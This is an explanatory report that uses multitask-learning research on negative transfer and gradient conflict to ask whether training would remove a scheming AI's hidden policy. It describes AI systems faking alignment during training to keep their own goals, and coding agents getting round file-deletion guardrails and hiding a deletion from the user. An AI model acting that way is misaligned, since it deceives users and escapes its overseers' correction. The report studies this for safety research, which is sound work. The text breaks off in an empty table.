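# Negative transfer and capacity interference when one network learns several policies

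## The question and the terms it uses

Multitask learning means training one neural network on several tasks at once. The tasks sometimes help each other, but sometimes one makes the network worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. The same issue arises in AI safety. Suppose a model behaves well under training but also has a hidden policy, a way of acting that it would show only when it judged it advantageous to act on its own goal. Does having the hidden policy make the model worse at the behaviour that training rewards? If so, would training remove the hidden policy?

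If the answer to both questions is yes, ordinary training works against such models even when nobody can detect them. Otherwise, a model can score well in training and still have a hidden policy, and developers have to look for it by other means.

### Weights, losses, gradient steps and policies

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input (the pixels of a photograph, say, or a text turned into numbers) passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The result is the input to the next layer, and the last layer's result is the network's output. Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights, so whatever a network has learned is stored in its weights.

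A loss is a number that grows with the error in the network's outputs, such as the squared difference between the network's answer and the correct one. Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues define a task as a loss function together with a dataset, and learning the task as finding the weights that minimize the loss on that dataset (*Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share; Fitting together Meta, Multi-Task, and Transfer Learning*, 2021). Since the dataset represents a wider range of cases, one can also define a task as a distribution of inputs together with a loss that training reduces on it.

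Training finds good weights by small steps. For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone changes a little, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. A gradient step moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its output is w, and the correct output is 3, with a loss of (w − 3)². At w = 2 the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. With η = 0.1, the step moves w to 2.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. Further steps bring w closer to 3. Large networks learn the same way, but each step usually uses a small random sample of the data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

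A gradient step depends only on how the loss on the training examples changes near the current weights. If a very different set of weights would do better, the gradient gives no information about it unless a downhill path leads there.

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions or outputs. The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a system for the results of its actions. A chess program's policy maps a position to a move, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to the next piece of text. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) applies the word to large models trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from large amounts of data without human labels. In fine-tuning, it learns from a reward function that developers have fitted to human judgements. This report counts both a fall in reward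 and a rise in loss as worse performance.

Strictly speaking, a network with fixed weights has one policy, since it is one function from inputs to outputs. Saying that it has two policies means that this function follows one rule in some situations and a different rule in others, as an employee might follow the safety rules only when the manager is in the room. How much of the network the two rules share is a separate and important question.

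### Hard parameter sharing

A supermarket scale with a camera might have to identify the fruit a customer puts on it, to set the price, and judge whether the fruit is overripe, to warn the staff. Both tasks need information about colour, shape and surface, and extracting it once takes less computation than extracting it in a separate network for each task. So the manufacturer builds one network with a shared block of layers, the trunk, that turns the picture into a list of features, and two small blocks, the branches, that use those features. One branch names the fruit and the other judges its ripeness.

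This design is hard parameter sharing ("parameters" is another word for weights). In the formal definition in *ATE-SG* (2023), a network for K tasks consists of K + 1 smaller networks: one trunk, which encodes the input for all the tasks, and K branches, each of which decodes the trunk's output independently of the others. For the scale, training minimises the sum

L = L_name(θ₀, θ₁) + L_ripe(θ₀, θ₂)

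where θ₀ are the weights of the trunk and θ₁ and θ₂ those of the branches. The naming branch θ₁ receives gradients from the naming task alone. The trunk θ₀ receives the sum of both tasks' gradients, and this is where one task can disturb the other.

*An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the design to work by Caruana in 1993 and reports one of its attractions, a lower risk of overfitting, which is the fitting of accidents in the training data. The more tasks the trunk has to serve, the less it can adapt itself to the quirks of any one of them. The design also saves memory and computation. For those practical reasons *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026), a study of models that predict cold-hardiness, adopts hard sharing, while warning that it may leave tasks more open to harmful interactions than soft sharing does. (Under soft sharing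 every task keeps its own network, and training only draws the networks' weights towards one another.)

The scale shows how such harm could arise. A brown banana is still a banana, so it helps to ignore browning when naming fruit, but browning is most of the evidence for ripeness. Upadhyay and colleagues similarly describe negative transfer as a case where even related tasks may have contradictory requirements, so that improving on one hinders another. The contradiction hurts only if the trunk lacks the capacity to compute separate features for shape and browning, from which each branch can use what it needs. A network's capacity is how much it can store and compute with its weights and internal dimensions.

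Many designs fall between full separation and full sharing. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks with small task-specific modules inside the trunk, so that the features for different tasks can diverge well before the output. Large language models are usually close to full sharing. A standard one has a single output part for all tasks, and the text of the request has to supply the context signal, which is the information about which task applies. Translation, arithmetic and conversation therefore use largely the same weights, as would any hidden policy.

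### What a schemer is

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that aims for high reward in training because it expects this to give itself or other AI systems power later. The schemers discussed here have goals that their developers did not intend. Such a model's aligned-looking policy is what it does in training, and its hidden policy is what it would do once it judged that acting on its own goal was worthwhile.

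Carlsmith reprints a 2019 toy example by Hubinger and colleagues. Training rewards a robot for going to place A, but the robot's own long-term goal is to reach place B. Gradient steps change the robot's weights during two rounds of training, and the weights then stay fixed for three more rounds. If the robot heads for B at once, it scores poorly and the gradient steps turn it into a robot that goes to A. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B three times. Real cases need not divide so neatly. Carlsmith points out that a model might escape human control during training, and that developers may keep updating a model after release. For a schemer, the dividing line is the point at which it can recognise a good opportunity to act without correction.

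Recent papers also use "scheming" more loosely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies it to any covert misalignment and counts coding agents that got round a guardrail against deleting files. *SchemeArena* (2026) requires a hidden long-term goal of self-protection or of gaining power. An agent could meet the first definition by hiding a single deleted file from its user, without any plan for how to behave in training. The question of whether scheming hinders training concerns models that scheme in Carlsmith's narrower sense, which perform an aligned-looking policy while keeping a hidden one.

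Direct evidence about scheming models is hard to get. Researchers study scheming with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train or prompt to show a behaviour. According to *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers tell the existing model organisms of scheming about their strategic situation, so it is hard to know whether scheming would arise in training without that information. This is a reason to study networks that learn several harmless policies, where experimenters can train with and without the second policy and compare the results.

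### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a hidden policy must cost training performance, and that training would therefore remove it, has four premises:

1. A schemer carries two policies.
2. The two policies compete for the same weights.
3. The competition raises the training loss.
4. Training acts on a rise of that size.

The argument fails if any one of its premises fails. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about a 41 per cent chance. Its failure would remove one reason for thinking that training does not produce schemers, but it would not show that training does produce them.

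Premise 1 is true by definition if it concerns only behaviour. The argument needs the stronger claim that the hidden policy adds to what the network must store or compute. A post on the Alignment Forum, *training trace priors*, gives the intuition that a deceptive model needs machinery to determine when and how it defects, and that this machinery must stay inactive throughout training, because otherwise the loss would rise and reveal the deception. A commenter objected that a network trained on sums of single digits in ascending order, such as 3 + 7, might correctly answer 10 + 2. The input would be new, but the network may have applied exactly the algorithm it learned in training. Deceptive behaviour could likewise come from the same algorithm as the good behaviour, in circumstances absent from training. The hidden policy might then take up few weights of its own, or none.

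Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but a very small network shows why they differ. Its output is a single weight w, and the loss is (w − 3)² on task A and (w − 1)² on task B. Each task alone can reach zero loss, but the lowest total loss for both is at w = 2, where each loss is 1. If the network also has a second weight v and an input c that is 0 on task A and 1 on task B, its output becomes w + vc, and both losses are zero when w = 3 and v = −2. Task B still uses w, but this no longer raises task A's loss. Tasks can therefore share weights and still each reach zero loss, provided that the network has enough weights and an input that tells the tasks apart.

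Unlike in this example, training a schemer computes a loss only for its aligned-looking policy, so no gradient directly trains the hidden policy. If the hidden policy raises the training loss, it does so by occupying weights or internal dimensions that could otherwise have lowered that loss. This requires the network to be capacity-bound, meaning that more weights or width would still lower the loss.

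Carlsmith relies on the same link between weights and performance, though he uses it on the other side. A schemer, he notes, can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. If a simpler goal takes fewer weights to store, the weights that it saves can go towards earning more reward, and training would then have a reason to favour schemers. He doubts that the saving is large. If a model with a trillion weights devotes at most 1 per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or one millionth of the whole. Even that figure overstates the saving, since a schemer needs to understand honesty too. The calculation is rough, and it concerns goals rather than whole policies, but it makes the size of the hidden policy a serious question for premise 3. If the hidden policy amounts to a goal and a condition for acting on it, the competition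 may be over very little; a large body of separate skills would be another matter. (Weights are also only one possible source of cost. Carlsmith gives more attention to the extra reasoning that a schemer must do.)

If premise 3 is false, training cannot select between deceptive and non-deceptive models by their loss. *does sgd produce deceptive alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that training eventually reaches zero loss and that both kinds of model can achieve it, then examines which kind SGD is more likely to find.

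Premise 4 concerns what Carlsmith calls slack, the amount of lost performance that training fails to remove. He compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and training with a lot of slack to a firm whose staff can drink martinis at lunch. He tentatively thinks that pretraining leaves less slack than fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and that developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

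Small differences can decide the outcome when there is little slack. Carlsmith imagines that for every goal that does not lead to scheming, there are 2¹⁰⁰ that do. If each gradient step can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps can overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. He says the ratio is invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps push against schemers. A gradient reaches only nearby weights, and Carlsmith allows that a model that lands on a schemer's goal early enough could keep it, even if SGD would otherwise favour a different kind of model. He also mentions the view that a schemer's disadvantages matter more early in training, when a model has less working capacity, though a model at that stage may be too weak to scheme.

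Training might also remove a hidden policy without any competition. Another commenter on *training trace priors* proposed weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Weights that do nothing to lower the loss have no gradient to restore them, so they drift towards zero. This would need neither premise 2 nor premise 3, but it would work only on weights that the hidden policy alone uses. The gradient would restore any weights that the good behaviour also needs.

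Multitask learning research bears mainly on premises 2 and 3, because its experiments compare a network that learns a task alone with one that learns the same task alongside other tasks. It provides little evidence about how a schemer would be structured internally or how much slack a particular training run leaves.

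## Negative transfer: what it is and what produces it

Researchers measure negative transfer by training one network on a task alone and another on that task together with a second, then comparing how well the two networks do on the first task. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, express the difference as a share of the loss that the task has on its own:

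I = (loss alone − loss together) / loss alone

A negative value means that sharing harmed the task. Suppose a network that learns only to judge ripeness has a loss of 0.40, and the supermarket scale's network, which also learns to name the fruit, has a ripeness loss of 0.46. Then I = (0.40 − 0.46) / 0.40 = −0.15, so sharing raised the ripeness loss by 15 per cent. If the naming loss is 0.50 in a network that learns only naming and 0.45 in the shared network, naming has a score of +0.10. Each task needs its own score because one training run can help one task and harm the other.

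Some papers use the plain difference instead. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the error without the other task from the error with it, so a positive number means harm. The ratio makes tasks with different kinds of loss comparable, but it grows very large when the loss from training on the task alone is close to zero.

Whether sharing a network harms a task depends on which other tasks share it and on how the network is trained. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, took 51 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained a target task together with each of the other 50 in turn. For each of the four targets they report, some partner tasks raised accuracy and others lowered it. They define negative transfer relative to a training algorithm, because the same tasks could show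 it under one algorithm but not another. Shaham and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference in translation came from poorly chosen training settings.

These scores usually come from data that the network did not train on, whereas premise 3 of the argument against hidden policies concerns the training loss. A second task can affect the two differently when data are scarce. If both networks reach the lowest possible loss on their training data, the second task cannot improve the first task's training loss, because a network of the same design trained on the first task alone could have used the same weights. The second task can still improve results on new data by reducing overfitting. The difference largely disappears in a training run that never repeats an example, because every example is then new to the network.

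### Capacity, contradiction and training dynamics

A shortage of capacity can cause harm, as in the supermarket scale, and a wider trunk fixes it. Extra width doesn't help when inputs that the network cannot tell apart have contradictory targets. Suppose a network has to translate "Good morning" into French half the time and into German the other half, and the input doesn't indicate which. If each language has one correct translation, the best the network can do is give each a probability of one half. Its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, however large it is, while a network that learned only French could reach zero. Shaham and colleagues' networks avoid this problem because every input starts with a token that names the target language. Hard parameter sharing avoids it by using separate branches.

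Training dynamics can also cause harm, because gradient steps may fail to reach weights that serve both tasks even where such weights exist. This can happen when one task has so much more data than another that nearly every step adjusts the trunk to the larger task. Translation researchers counter this by sampling rare language pairs more often than their share of the data. The probability of picking a pair is proportional to its share raised to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. With two language pairs, one of which makes up 1 per cent of the data, the rarer pair is picked 1 per cent of the time at T = 1 and about 29 per cent at T = 5. T = 5 was a common choice, but Shaham and colleagues found that in their larger models a T of 1 or 2 usually reduced the harm to the common pairs while preserving the rare pairs' gains.

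Contradiction and swamping both come from a second task's training data. A hidden policy has none, so the argument has to rely on capacity. (A schemer that mistook a training episode for a real opportunity would lose reward, but it would lose it through bad judgement, and more weights would help only if they improved its judgement.)

### When the shared layer is too narrow

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, study a version of hard parameter sharing simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers. The trunk is a matrix B that turns the input into r numbers by weighted sums, and r is the shared width. Task i has a branch A_i, a list of r weights that combines those numbers into one prediction. Training on k tasks minimises the total squared error

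L = Σᵢ ‖XᵢBAᵢ − yᵢ‖²

where the rows of Xᵢ are task i's inputs and yᵢ holds the correct answers. Since BAᵢ is itself just a list of d weights, the network performs an ordinary linear regression on each task. Call the best list for task i on its own its solution, sᵢ. A network that learns only this task can reach the solution with a width of 1.

If r is at least k, B can store each task's solution in its own column, and each branch can select its column. Wu and colleagues prove that an optimum of this kind always exists. At that optimum, every task has the same solution it would have had if trained alone, so training the tasks together neither helps nor harms them.

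If the width r is smaller than the number of tasks k, the network may not have room for all the solutions. In the simplest case, the inputs cover every direction equally, and the solutions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A network trained on any one task reaches zero loss, but a network of width r trained on all k has a total loss of k − r. With ten tasks and width 7, the total loss is therefore 3 out of a possible 10. The network might learn nothing about three of the tasks, or it might do somewhat worse on all ten.

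The width a network needs can be smaller than the number of tasks it learns. Three solutions that lie in one plane fit into a width of 2, because each is a combination of the same two directions. Similarly, a hidden policy built from features that the aligned-looking policy already uses would need no extra width.

*When Multi-Task Learning Works* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) recommends keeping the shared layer fairly narrow so that tasks can help one another, because a shared module that is too large can memorise every task separately. In tests on six text classification tasks, the best separate networks had a combined width of 1,205 and an average accuracy of 82.6 per cent, while a single shared network did best at a width of 100, with an average of 85.1 per cent. Despite the higher average, accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 85.7 to 78.7 per cent, which is a score of about −0.49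 if the error rate serves as the loss.

### Two solutions at an angle

Most pairs of tasks are neither identical nor at right angles. Suppose two tasks have equal weight and noise-free data, their inputs vary equally in every direction, and their solutions s₁ and s₂ have length 1 and meet at an angle φ. At width 1, B is a single direction b, which each branch can only stretch, shrink or reverse. The closest that task 1 can get to s₁ along the line through b leaves a squared error equal to the squared sine of the angle between b and s₁. The best compromise puts b halfway between the two solutions, so each task loses

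sin²(φ/2) = (1 − cos φ)/2

If φ is more than 90 degrees, one branch can reverse b, so the general formula for each task's loss is (1 − |cos φ|)/2. At 60 degrees each task loses 0.25, a quarter of the variation in its correct answers. At 90 degrees the total loss is 1, which agrees with k − r for two tasks at width 1. A width of 2 removes the loss at any angle, since B can then hold both solutions.

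The relative measure I is undefined here because each task has zero loss when trained alone. If noise in the data adds 0.5 to every loss, the loss at 60 degrees rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and I is −0.5. If the noise adds 2, the same interference gives an I of only −0.125. A small relative score may therefore mean only that most of the loss was unavoidable.

Unequal weights change how the loss is divided between the tasks. If the tasks are 60 degrees apart and task 1 has nine times the weight of task 2, the best b lies about 3 degrees from s₁. Task 1 then loses about 0.003 and task 2 about 0.70. If task 2 has zero weight, the best b lies along s₁ and task 1 loses nothing.

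A hidden policy is like that zero-weight task, because training computes no loss for it. In the linear model, the best network weights don't use width for such a task if doing so would make the others worse. A network with a hidden policy that worsened its performance on the other tasks would therefore not be at its optimum, and we would have to explain why gradient steps had not moved it there. Wu and colleagues show that in the linear model, when all the tasks have the same inputs, every local minimum is also a global one. They add that this result does not extend to networks with nonlinear layers, so a real network might get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

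### Why similar solutions can still interfere

The angle between two solutions measures how far apart they are only if the inputs vary equally in every direction. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + 0.1x₂ on task A and x₁ − 0.1x₂ on task B, where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated measurements. The solutions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only about 11 degrees apart. If both measurements have a typical spread of 1, the x₂ term hardly matters, and a network of width 1 misses only about 1 per cent of the variation in each task's answers. If x₂ instead has a spread of 10, its term matters as much as x₁ does, and because the term has opposite signs in the two tasks, the network misses half the variation in each.

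Wu and colleagues capture this with a task's covariance, the matrix XᵢᵀXᵢ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and which measurements vary together. They prove that a source task with enough data brings the shared solution close to the target's if a quantity c is at most 1/3. To get c, they multiply the sine of the angle between the solutions by the condition number of the target's inputs, which is the ratio of their largest spread to their smallest. In the example, c is about 0.2 when the spreads are equal and about 2 when they differ tenfold, so the guarantee doesn't apply in the second case.

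The covariances of the two tasks' inputs can also differ. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the source and target solutions had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the target's inputs varied a hundred times as much in some directions as in the rest. A source whose inputs had the same covariance helped the target. A second source had the same solution as the first, but its inputs varied most in other directions. Training on a few examples from this source harmed the target, and only training on many helped. A few such examples give little information about the weights on which the target most depends.

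To test whether this matters outside simulations, Wu and colleagues gave each task its own matrix, which could realign the task's inputs before they reached the shared layers. This raised the average score of BERT-large, a 2018 language model, by 2.35 per cent on five language-understanding tasks. The result fits the theory, but the matrices also gave each task extra weights, which might have raised the score even without realignment.

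A difference in covariance does not always do harm. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, analyze transfer at width 1 with noisy, limited data. They describe a case in which two tasks have the same solution and a source with a different covariance always helps more than one with a matching covariance, provided the source has fewer examples than the target. If it has more, the matching source is better.

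They also show that source data can help or harm depending on how much there is. Their target task has 300 noisy examples with 100 measurements each, and μ sets how far apart the two tasks' solutions typically are. By their formulas, source data help in any amount if μ is below 0.25 and harm in any amount if μ is above about 0.43. Between those values, source data help up to a point and then start to harm. Additional source examples average out the noise in the shared solution, but they also pull it towards the source's solution. The larger task dominates the smaller one even at the exact optimum, so poor gradient steps do not cause the harm. With only two tasks, a width of 2 would prevent this interference.

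### Harm measured on alloys and languages

Joint training can harm tasks that look closely related. Kang recounts in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) that computer vision researchers had already found this for many pairs of tasks. Kang's own study used 52,388 alloy samples with a measured electrical resistivity, only 800 with a measured hardness, and 840 for a third task, predicting whether an alloy forms a glass. Separate small networks explained 89.7 per cent of the variation in resistivity and 83.2 per cent in hardness, averaged over five training runs. A network with a shared trunk explained 84.2 and 72.4 per cent. If the unexplained variation serves as the loss, the relative scores are about −0.5 and −0.6.

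Kang then removed resistivity samples and kept all the hardness data:

| Resistivity samples | Variation in hardness explained by the shared network |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.0% |
| 5,000 | 86.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.5% |
| 25,000 | 75.6% |
| 52,388 | 66.8% |

The imbalance clearly mattered, but it is less clear whether the resistivity data ever helped. The result with 5,000 samples beats the separate hardness network's 83.2 per cent. However, a network trained only on hardness reached 86.8 per cent in another of Kang's experiments, and even the best mixture did not improve on that.

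The cause of the harm is also uncertain. Kang multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to make up for the imbalance, and he reports that this made the gradients unstable. With a factor of 10, a shared network explained 76.1 per cent of the variation in hardness, so the larger factor may have caused some of the harm. He also blames gradient conflict, although the gradients he measured for the two tasks were on average almost exactly at right angles. Removing data while keeping the network the same size cannot show whether a wider trunk would have prevented the harm on the full set.

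*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, measured harm between languages. It trained language models with 2 billion weights on one language or on an equal mixture of two. It recorded the loss that a one-language model reached after 42 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then counted how many tokens the two-language model needed to reach the same loss on that language. A score of zero means that the two-language model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in that language, so adding the second language did not change how much text the model needed in the first. A negative score means that it needed more than 84 billion.

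Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 language table from other training results. Some related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped one another, but the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Taken at face value, these averages correspond to about 94 and 100 billion tokens of text in the language of interest instead of 84 billion, or 12 and 20 per cent more.

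At this size, then, learning a second language commonly impairs models moderately. The score measures this impairment as a delay in reaching a given loss. A delayed model may be short of capacity, or it may only be learning more slowly.

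## Gradient conflict and how well it predicts harm

Two tasks can slow each other's training even in a network with enough capacity for both, because a gradient step that lowers one task's loss may raise the other's. Researchers who design training methods call this gradient conflict and often blame it for negative transfer.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses on the shared weights. A small step along the first task's gradient, θ − ηg₁, changes the second task's loss by about

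ΔL₂ ≈ −η g₁ · g₂

The inner product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two tasks' gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small gradient descent step on the first task raises the second task's loss. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions, 0 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they point in the same direction. For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the inner product is −1 and the cosine is about −0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees.

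Papers define gradient conflict differently. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares the tasks' gradients with each other, while *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares each task's gradient with the sum over all tasks. In the example, the sum is (0, 1). A small step along it lowers the second task's loss and leaves the first task's unchanged, so the pair conflicts under the first definition but not the second.

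Two gradients with a positive cosine can also have opposite signs on individual weights. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, yet they push the second weight in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained on several wordings of the same tasks. The cosines were consistently positive and fairly high, but many of the gradients' components still had opposite signs.

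The small networks from the start of this report show why gradient conflict at one step need not predict lasting harm. With a single weight w, the losses (w − 3)² and (w − 1)² cannot both reach zero, so some harm is permanent, yet both gradients at w = 0 point the same way and their cosine is 1. The network with output w + vc has conflicting gradients at w = 2 and v = 0, where they are (−2, 0) and (2, 2) with a cosine of −0.71, but it can still bring both losses to zero.

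### When opposed gradients do damage

Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since the sum of the gradients still gives a downhill direction for the total loss. They expect damage when the gradients oppose each other, one is much larger than the other, and the curvature is also high, so the slope changes quickly along the step.

Suppose two tasks have losses 50x² and (x − 1.1)²/2, and the shared weight x is at 0.1. Each loss is 0.5, and the gradients are 10 and −1. A gradient step of size 0.02 on the summed loss moves x to −0.08. By a linear estimate, the first loss should fall by 1.8 and the second should rise by 0.18. But the first loss curves so sharply that the step overshoots its minimum at 0. The first loss falls by only 0.18 while the second rises by about 0.20, so the total rises. With half the step size, the total would have fallen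 from 1 to about 0.60.

Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the fraction is −1/2, so g₁′ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). This is at right angles to g₂, so it no longer opposes it. The same operation turns g₂ into (0, 1). The combined step follows (0.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 1), so it also lowers the first task's loss, and to first order the second task improves as fast as before. With more than two tasks, the method adjusts each task's gradient by going through the other tasks in random order and projecting away each conflict. It leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged.

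Projection can also stop training too early. For two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Yu and colleagues prove that it reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the cosine between the gradients is exactly −1. The second case occurs in the network with a single weight. If training starts at w = 0 and takes very small steps, projection cancels both gradients just after w passes 1, where the total loss is about 4. Following the sum of the gradients without projection leads to w = 2, where the total loss is 2. Yu and colleagues expect early stopping of this kind to be rare in practice because random sampling makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely.

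They also prove conditions under which one projected step beats one plain step. Besides high curvature and a large enough step size, the cosine must be at most −Φ, where

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

Φ is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. At a cosine of −0.71, the theorem applies only if one gradient is at least 2.4 times as long as the other. The lengths in the worked example are 1 and 1.41, so the theorem does not guarantee that projection would help there.

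### Projection against tuned loss weights

A simpler approach gives each task's loss a fixed multiplier, or loss weight, and minimises the weighted sum. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) applies this to translation from English into French and Chinese by varying the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent. The resulting models trace a trade-off curve, along which one language improves only if the other gets worse. PCGrad and four other specialised methods only produced models on that curve when trained with the same batch size and number of steps. In most runs, the loss weights that these methods implicitly apply hardly changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weighting.

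The result was different for Romanian, which had 610,320 examples to French's 41 million. The training loss showed a trade-off curve, but on new data one fixed mixture was best for both languages. The special methods settled near equal loss weights and did significantly worse than that mixture, apparently because those weights did too little to prevent overfitting on Romanian.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) minimised the plain sum of the losses, without tuning the loss weights, and added standard techniques such as early stopping. This matched or beat specialised multi-task methods on image classification and reinforcement learning benchmarks. They suggest that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting. If so, a method can improve results on new data without lowering the training loss.

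Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poor tuning of the comparison models. When they simulated searches over only three learning rates, the choice of rates moved the results 6 to 7 times as much as the random seed did. Researchers who repeat their runs with several seeds can therefore still mistake better tuning for a better method. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which belongs to the same line of work on combining gradients, still lists these findings as the main criticism of that work.

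Tasks can still be competing when training matches the results of the special methods. At a minimum of the weighted loss w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, the weighted gradients sum to zero, so either both gradients are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. Complete conflict at the end of training can therefore indicate that the network has reached the best available compromise. Changing the gradients cannot remove a trade-off caused by a lack of capacity.

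Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning*, give an example in which conflict became more frequent but harm decreased. They fine-tuned SAM, a pretrained image model, to label objects, estimate depth and judge the orientation of surfaces in indoor scenes. Under plain joint training, 31.9 per cent of gradient comparisons showed conflict, and results were on average 6.8 per cent worse than those of separate networks. With CAGrad, a method related to projection, conflict rose to 34.3 per cent, but results were 1.8 per cent better than those of separate networks. Plain joint training used equal loss weights, and tuning them might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

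Zhang and colleagues still argue that reducing conflict helps within a model of a given size. When they trained only about 31 per cent of SAM's shared weights and froze the rest, conflict fell to 26.3 per cent and the average shortfall to 5.3 per cent. But freezing weights also limits overfitting, and they name this as one possible reason for the gain.

### What changes the amount of measured conflict

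If conflict measured competition for capacity, widening the network should reduce it. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) changed one setting at a time and measured how much the share of conflicting gradient pairs varied. They used DomainNet, a set of images in six styles such as photographs and sketches, and seven tasks from Taskonomy, such as depth estimation.

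| Setting changed | Variance of conflict share, Taskonomy (× 10⁻⁴) | Variance of conflict share, DomainNet (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 47.6 | 2.25 |
| Depth of the decoder | 5.06 | – |
| Depth of the encoder | 2.63 | 1.09 |
| Width of the network | 1.73 | 0.40 |
| Batch size | – | 2.40 |

On DomainNet, batch size produced six times as much variance in gradient conflict as width did, although the widest network was four times as wide as the narrowest. On Taskonomy, the learning rate produced about 27 times as much variance as width. These ratios are rough because they depend on the range over which each setting varied. Model size did affect harm. Larger models tended to gain more from joint training, and for photographs paired with sketches, joint training went from worse than separate training to better as models grew.

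Batch size affects the measured cosine because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Independent noise in two tasks' gradients makes both longer but adds nothing to their inner product on average, so the cosine shrinks towards zero. If noise doubles both lengths, a true cosine of 0.2 becomes about 0.05, and its sign flips more easily from batch to batch. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), across 100 tasks that combine images and text, a gradient averaged over 200 examples had a mean cosine of only 0.85 with the same task's gradient over 1,000 examples.

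Gradients computed on different inputs partly reflect how the inputs differ, even if the tasks need the same features. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between gradient cosines and the relations between tasks when every task had labels for the same molecules. The correlation weakened as the experimenters split the molecules into separate sets for each task.

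Royer and colleagues also found that conflicts often became more frequent late in training, while the loss was still falling. Models with very frequent conflicts usually performed poorly, but at lower levels the amount of conflict did not track performance. The measure was more useful for comparing tasks. In DomainNet, the quick drawings stood out both for their conflicts with other styles and for their performance in joint training.

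### Conflict in larger models

Li and colleagues' *PiKE* measured gradients in two language models during pretraining. One had 1 billion weights and learned from text in English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic, and the other had 750 million weights and learned from six kinds of English text. The cosines between gradients started high and fell during training, but they seldom dropped below −0.1 for pairs of languages and stayed mostly positive for pairs of English text types. PCGrad did about as well as simply mixing the tasks in each batch, as expected of a method that changes gradients only when they conflict.

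Even without gradient conflict, the languages did not necessarily help one another. If two tasks' gradients have equal length and cosine c, a batch split evenly between the tasks lowers the first task's loss (1 + c)/2 times as fast as a batch devoted to that task. At c = 0, the model therefore needs twice as many tokens in total to reach the same loss. Non-negative cosines would imply at most twice as many, but Longpre and colleagues found that two-language models needed more than twice as many on average. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and languages and the formula ignores curvature, but it suggests that languages can slow each other down without much gradient conflict.

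Larger vision models showed the opposite combination, more conflict with better results. Zhang and colleagues trained three sizes of Swin, a pretrained image model, on the indoor-scene tasks:

| Model | Gradient conflicts | Overlap with correct object labels | Mean error in surface angle |
|---|---|---|---|
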